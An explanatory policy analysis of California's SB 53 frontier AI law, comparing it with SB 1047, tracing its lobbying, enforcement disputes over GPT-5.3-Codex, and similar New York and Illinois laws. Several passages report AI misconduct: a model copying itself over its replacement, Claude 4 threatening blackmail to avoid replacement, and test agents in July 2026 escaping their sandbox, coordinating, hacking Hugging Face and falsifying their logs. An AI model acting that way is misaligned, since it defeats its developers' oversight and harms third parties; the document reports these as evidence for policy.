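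| Company revenue | Above $100 million | Above $500 million for the full set of duties; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
| Shutdown | Developers had to disclose whether they could shut a model down | No longer among the subjects they must cover |
| Models used inside the company | Public disclosure of risk assessments | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable |

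Two of these changes conflict with Newsom's objections to SB 1047. The rewrite removed smaller models that earlier drafts had covered, though he had criticized SB 1047 for leaving such models out. He had also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final bill took away the Attorney General's power to update the definitions, so the Legislature must pass another law to change the threshold.

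The bill did become stricter in one respect. At a committee hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why a catastrophe had to involve 100 people. By September 2, the threshold was 50.

Some of the clearest statements of the agent view also survived the bargaining. The final definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so the September 5 text requires developers to report a deceptive model at an earlier stage than a stolen one.

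This happened despite objections. The California Legislature quotes a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. The group wanted thresholds based on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses, which is close to the product view. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for the cost of computing. SB 1047 had used a computing-cost threshold, but committee staff describe the $100 million in SB 53's earlier text as a revenue threshold.

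### What companies and trade groups wanted

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support SB 53 publicly. In its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already followed similar practices, but warned that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

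SB 53 would penalize a company for breaking its own plan, but it set no minimum standard for the plan's contents, a weakness that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about in 2024. The bill also gave companies 15 days to report an incident and left contractors without whistleblower protection, both of which Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Anthropic may not have requested them again in 2025, and the 15-day deadline was already in Wiener's July draft.

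The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. In a joint letter about the September 5 text, they argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size." They objected to sparing companies with less than $500 million in revenue, since small companies can build dangerous models too.

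In its poll on SB 1047 a year earlier, the Chamber had warned of fines for small startups. Now it wanted a bill that would treat small developers more like large ones. The groups accurately quoted the governor's experts on the dangers of thresholds based on company size. But Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that a revenue-based exemption may be appropriate if the aim is to protect startups, which is the reason legislators gave for the exemption in SB 53.

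The groups made several other requests:

- a statement that developers are not responsible for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified
- no duty to justify redactions in published documents
- more flexibility when a company needs longer than 15 days to investigate an incident
- at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty

The Legislature did not amend the bill again after September 5, so it granted none of these.

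In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI said that California should treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed federal or international frameworks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 allows a small part of this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with comparable federal rules on incident reporting. Google, which had opposed SB 1047, took no public position on SB 53. Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation.

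Some of the bill's supporters, such as the AI Futures Project, held the agent view. Labor unions, children's groups and the University of California also supported the bill. The Secure AI Project and its allies mentioned loss of control in their letter of support, but only as one of several risks the state needed more information about. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quotes them describing the bill's requirements for large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." That was a good argument for passing the bill, but it also suggests that the bill would do little to change how companies behaved, at least while they kept their voluntary promises.

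### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. The San Francisco Public Press gives the Assembly vote as 57 to 7, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives an early count of 45 to 7. The totals probably differ because Assembly members can add their votes after the first count.

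SB 53 passed the Assembly by a much wider margin than SB 1047, which had passed there 48 to 16. The Senate margin was 21 votes for both bills. Support in both houses now exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though legislators who vote for a bill don't always vote to override the governor.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the experts' report a "roadmap" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. He did not mention his 2024 objections to regulating models by size and ignoring high-risk settings, or explain why they no longer applied to a bill with the same compute threshold. Neither this message nor his veto message mentioned AI acting on its own, though SB 53 did.

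He wrote most about the federal government. Without national standards, he thought, California could provide a model for other governments. If Washington adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, he wanted the Legislature to align state law with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules.

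## What SB 53 requires, compared with SB 1047

SB 53 applies to the companies that train advanced AI models. A bank that uses another company's model to answer customers has no obligations under the law. MultiState (2025) identifies this as the feature that distinguishes SB 53 from bills aimed at deployers, though SB 1047 also had it.

### Which companies the law covers

As enacted, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or started a training run that it intends to take past that number. Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum training cost, so a company that spent $80 million to reach 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but would have had no developer's duties under SB 1047.

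The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 3 × 10^25 to teach the model to reason. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. SB 1047 had no rule for adding these stages together. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition covers only companies that use that much computing themselves or intend to.

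SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. SB 1047 had no such condition. SB 53 therefore excludes specialized models of any size, including the small ones that Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for missing. For example, a model trained only on genetic sequences falls outside SB 53 no matter how much computing power its training used.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a big supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify. A startup that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing would have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

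### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including which abilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards the company would then apply and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also cover the risks of using its models internally, such as "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms."

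The company decides what its framework promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen, and another promises only that its executives will discuss the matter first. Both frameworks may satisfy the law. If both companies release such a model after their executives discuss it, only the first has broken its promise, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

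Under SB 53, a large developer can also weaken its framework later. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 1047 required a safety protocol whose protections amounted to reasonable care, so a promise to hold a meeting would not have been enough.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether it follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar helped write, describes the law more generously, as empowering government bodies to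 verify what companies claim. The state receives reports and can sue over false ones, but the statute contains no power to inspect a company or test its models, so ARI's description is closer to the text.

### Reports on new models and internal use

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model.

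Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full version of a safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, although the Attorney General could presumably seek the full text in a lawsuit.

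Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries stay confidential. Committee staff defended this requirement by arguing that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment." They cited the governor's experts, who had warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight. On the agent view, this risk justifies regulating a model before it has customers.

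### The definition of catastrophic risk

All these assessments concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

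- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition requires both harm on this scale and one of the listed acts. The Future of Privacy Forum presents them as alternatives. On that reading, a model that evaded its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could do no harm.

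SB 53's definition leaves out most cyberattacks that people direct. If a hacker followed a model's precise instructions and did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, SB 1047 would have treated the damage as a critical harm. Under SB 53, the attack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful supervision or evaded someone's control. Helping with weapons is the only misuse the definition covers when a human remains in charge throughout.

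The Legislature's findings, which open the law and explain its purpose, list loss of control among the risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions." A machine can malfunction without having goals, so "malfunctions" fits the product view. "Evading" is harder to explain that way, because it describes something the model does to the people in charge of it.

### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

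- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or "exfiltration" (removal from the company's systems), if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

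Only the deception item has an exclusion for evaluations, which applies when the deception happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." If a model broke out of a test and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report the loss of control. The exclusion covers tests of whether a model lies to its supervisors. But a test of hacking skills usually isn't designed to elicit deception, so a developer would struggle to rely on the exclusion if a model fooled the company's monitors during one.

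Without an exclusion for deliberate testing, a company that searched hard for deception would have to file many more reports than one that never looked. But much of the evidence of deceptive behavior comes from such tests. Committee staff told legislators about an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was supposed to go. In another, Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. Staff added that experts disagree considerably about the danger. Anthropic itself published the blackmail result, and SB 53 would not have required it to report the experiment as an incident.

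The injury requirement leaves a larger gap. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million without injuring anyone. The developer has to report the theft only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 also failed to cover a real break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

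Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case, so SB 53 gives developers more time for most incidents and less for the most urgent. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review those reports.

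### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns about their company to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

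The Future of Privacy Forum writes that SB 53 protects contractors too, but the final text mentions only employees. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer in another department could use it to report that the company had lied about its framework, but perhaps not to report a dangerous model if the company had broken no rule.

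The whistleblower section has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of model weights that leads to property loss, even if nobody is hurt, and it covers foundation models below the compute threshold. This definition affects only which employees qualify for protection and doesn't add to the incidents that a company must report.

### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that concealed a deadly incident would violate SB 53 without owing this fine.

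The fine punishes a developer for breaking the act and does not compensate anyone for harm. If a model contributed to 60 deaths but its developer had followed its framework and reported on time, the developer would owe nothing under SB 53. A developer that skipped a test promised in its framework could owe up to $1 million even if nobody died. If people did die, their families might use the skipped test as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit under existing law.

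SB 53 as enacted sets no higher penalty for repeat offenders. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of US$10 million for repeated violations, but the $10 million cap was in an earlier draft.

SB 1047's penalties for serious violations would have been much larger than SB 53's, because they rose with the cost of training the model. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and injunctions. SB 53 does not provide for damages and allows injunctions only in whistleblower cases.

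### The yearly review of the definitions

By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Committee staff expected that the department might propose criteria based on what models can do.

But the law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These instructions favor training compute over tests of a model's abilities, even though the review is supposed to keep the law from depending on an outdated measure.

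### The five questions applied to both texts

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, with a separate fine-tuning test | A general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning; revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| Who bears the duty? | Developers, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers, with most duties on large ones |
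| Which harm does it name? | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model with limited oversight, and other harms as grave | Weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model, and evasion of human control |
| When does it apply? | From before training until after release | Mostly from internal use onward, with no safety steps before training |
| What does it impose? | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits, disclosure, and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Disclosure, incident reports and compliance with the company's own framework |

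SB 53 and SB 1047 are fairly similar in their triggers and the developers they cover. They differ most in what the developer must do, as the example of a theft of model weights shows.

### If someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^26 operations, spending $210 million on computing. An intruder copies the weights to a server abroad. The company discovers the theft the next morning, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

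Under SB 1047, the company would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The theft would probably have met that condition if the model could help build a weapon, since the thief could remove its safeguards, but not if the model had shown no dangerous abilities in any test. The Attorney General could then have asked whether the company's security was reasonable for a target of skilled attackers. The bill allowed percentage penalties for harms that included "theft or misappropriation of property." If poor security had caused the theft, and a court had accepted that stolen weights are stolen property, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the computing cost, or $21 million.

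Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to report the theft. Stolen weights are reportable only if death or bodily injury results, and the provision on deception by a model doesn't apply because this model hasn't deceived anyone. If someone later dies because of the stolen copy, the company must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it may never learn which model the killer used. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable, a duty that SB 53 doesn't include.

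The company could still face a penalty over its framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights. It could owe up to $1 million if it had promised to keep them on isolated computers and hadn't done so, but it would owe nothing if it had promised less and kept that promise. It could stay silent, but it couldn't falsely assure the public that its weights were safe. SB 53 would also protect an employee responsible for these risks who told the Attorney General about the theft, if the theft created a specific and substantial danger, even though the company had no duty to report it.

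The result might be different if the model copied its own weights to the outside server. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the "escape" of the weights if it raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires the developer to report the copying if the model deceived its monitors in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model used a connection that someone had left open, there might be no deception, and the developer might then have nothing to report under SB 53.

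### More language about control, fewer duties

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and much of its language reflecting the agent view. The table shows the relevant wording in SB 53 beside the closest wording in SB 1047.

| Part of the law | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | "loss of control" | "If not properly subject to human controls" |
| Definition of the harm | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
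| Definition of the harm | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | None |
| Safety document | "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" | None |
| Reportable incidents | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" |
| Reportable incidents | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | None |

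SB 53 is more explicit than SB 1047 about a model that works against its developer. But its reporting rule for loss of control is narrower, because it applies only after a death or injury.

SB 53 contains no general duty of care. Its findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," but findings aren't enforceable. The law also doesn't require audits or bar the release of dangerous models. The main safety duty that remains is to follow the framework that the company wrote for itself. A large developer must therefore explain how it manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight, but it doesn't have to be able to shut that model down.

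## SB 53 in its first months and its influence on other governments

Since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Many already had something similar. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published policies on catastrophic risk since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them and explains what it will do if a model has them. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise mainly risked embarrassment, but now it could also owe California a fine.

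### How easily outsiders can check the frameworks

Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they don't notice that the company has changed it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these policies. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

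Suppose a company once promised outside testing of every model and now promises it only "where appropriate." The company has fully disclosed the change if it announces that some models will no longer get outside tests, but only partly if it says no more than that the section on outside testing is different.

By this measure, companies left 30 percent of the important changes undisclosed and disclosed another 34 percent only in part. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not fully disclose 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

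A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of classification for these figures, and only Zhu checked its work, even though Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. The versions also go back to 2023, so the figures partly describe companies' habits before SB 53 and can't show whether the law changed them.

But the law does little to correct those habits. It requires companies to justify any material change. Zhu points out that a justification explains why the document changed, which is different from listing what changed. SB 53 also doesn't define a "material" change or require companies to keep old versions online.

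In December 2025 Anthropic began publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it promises, in almost the same words as SB 53, to explain material changes within 30 days. By July 2026 the document was in its fourth version. Anthropic provides a list of the changes, but it has withdrawn the first three versions, so a new reader can't check the list against them. The company does better with its Responsible Scaling Policy, publishing marked-up copies of each revision since version 2.2. Elon Musk's xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

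Even less is public about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant OpenAI thought it might be capable enough to help people do significant damage.

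According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

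OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. There it said the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

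Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, by then the general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said of the framework's criteria, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

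The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at another company, but described its monitoring of the rest of the industry only in general terms (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the office ever pursued the February complaint. Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find several violations.

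### What happens when a company writes its own rule

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't instruct them to read frameworks that way. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI would therefore still need a court to accept its reading, or at least to find the wording too unclear to prove a violation.

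OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute lawfully by removing the promise from its framework just before the release, then publishing the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for withdrawing the promise first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

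The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework had promised something fairly specific. If it had promised "appropriate safeguards," the group would have had much less to compare with the release. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next version should be vaguer. But the law did give OpenAI a reason to explain publicly how it had read its framework and what its tests had found, and others could then dispute that explanation.

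The disputed promise reflects the agent view. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as risky because it might enable cyberattacks, but the missing safeguards were meant to protect against the model's own deception and sabotage. The Legislature had not written the requirement for those safeguards. A company's framework can bring the agent view into California law in more detail than the statute does, and the company can remove it in the next revision.

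### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to SB 53.

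The act still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), large developers must "describe in detail" how they will test for catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. SB 53 requires only a description. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The amendments created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, while California has no regulator dedicated to frontier AI.

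Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act clearly draws on SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, including the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. These developers must also submit to the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

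The main difference is that Illinois requires a third-party audit every year. The table compares the three laws on this and on incident reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
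| Required third-party audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois developers will send incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Those two offices will also enforce the act, which gives injured people no new right to sue. Some duties begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

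Illinois will require audits two years earlier than the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have in California. The Illinois act also sets rules on what auditors may see and what they must publish, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with good access could examine test results that the public never saw and judge whether they supported the company's claim about autonomy. But an audit of whether a company follows its framework can't do much if the framework commits the company to very little.

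Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the major developers operate in all three states. If so, the strictest state's rules matter most, and Illinois can require San Francisco-based OpenAI and Anthropic to undergo the audits that California's legislators decided not to require. Wiener expects audits to return to California too. In February 2026 he predicted that this might happen under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said it was too soon to judge how well SB 53 was working.

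Support for this kind of law extends beyond Democrats. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, describes mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53's influence outside the United States is harder to establish. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 53, the code asks developers for safety frameworks and incident reports, with reports due in as little as two days when critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require such frameworks too and cite California as an example. The proposal comes from researchers, and Chinese guidance had already named loss of control as a risk in 2024.

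### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can preempt state AI laws, and can even bar states from regulating AI at all. Opponents of these laws have tried several times since SB 53 was introduced to get Congress to preempt them.

The first attempt at preemption was a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. In November, Republicans in Congress tried again, this time hoping to add preemption to the annual defense bill, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. A group of 36 attorneys general, including those of conservative states such as Idaho, Louisiana and Tennessee, urged Congress to refuse, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress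 to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the defense bill in December without the provision.

On December 11, 2025, shortly before the defense bill's final passage, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. Zhang and colleagues write that preempting laws like SB 53 would generally still take an act of Congress. The task force can sue, but it must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

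*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) names California's laws among the task force's targets. But no federal suit against SB 53 appears to have followed, and the law was still in force in November 2026. Wiener called it "outrageous" for the administration to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. He proposed SB 53 as a national standard instead.

Two later proposals in Congress would combine preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan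 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

That wording would probably block SB 53, whose duties fall on companies because they develop frontier models. It would be much less likely to block a state law on how insurers or hospitals use AI. Most of the 18 AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024 concern particular uses, so the draft would tend to preserve state laws based on the product view and block those aimed at models.

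The other proposal is stricter. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. By mid-September they had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

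Such a law would resemble SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would go further than SB 1047 on releases, because that bill left the developer to judge whether a model was safe enough. Cruz described the aim as preventing catastrophes that involve biological or nuclear threats, which suggests a concern about misuse, so the power to block models doesn't show that the senators hold the agent view.

Neither draft has legal force unless Congress enacts it. If federal rules were at least as protective as SB 53, replacing the state law with them would be close to what Newsom asked for when he signed SB 53.

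### What California still lacks

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published the most detailed guidance so far on how California should carry out SB 53. Ziosi and twelve co-authors see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They write that risks considered hypothetical a year earlier were now well documented. For example, models had found and exploited unknown flaws in software and had gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

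California still had to work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a more precise framework would have left OpenAI less room to choose how to interpret it.

Ziosi and the co-authors also think the state needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models. SB 53 lets companies decide how far to involve outside assessors, and a state that requires audits will still need qualified auditors. They also call for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and might rapidly make itself more capable. The tests in SB 1047 would have covered part of this danger, but SB 53 doesn't specifically require such a test.

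Several contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the governor's expert group, finished his work on the report at Carnegie and is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, went to OpenAI. Michael Chen, also one of Zhang's co-authors, moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and states that the contributors did their work on it beforehand. The moves don't discredit the report's advice, much of which would mean more scrutiny for AI companies, but they show how small the pool of experts is. A state that wants independent checks on AI companies will have to recruit from the same pool as those companies.

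The report also recommends making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which SB 53's narrow definitions make difficult.

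## The 2026 OpenAI break-in, the state's lawsuit and the new bills

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured experimental models' hacking skills in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had asked them to do. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and called it unprecedented. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts.

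According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. Mission Local says the agents were trying to steal the answers to the hacking test. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score them.

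### Why the state said there was nothing to report

On August 10, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

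The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

| Reportable incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
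| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Falsified records; the increase in risk is debatable |

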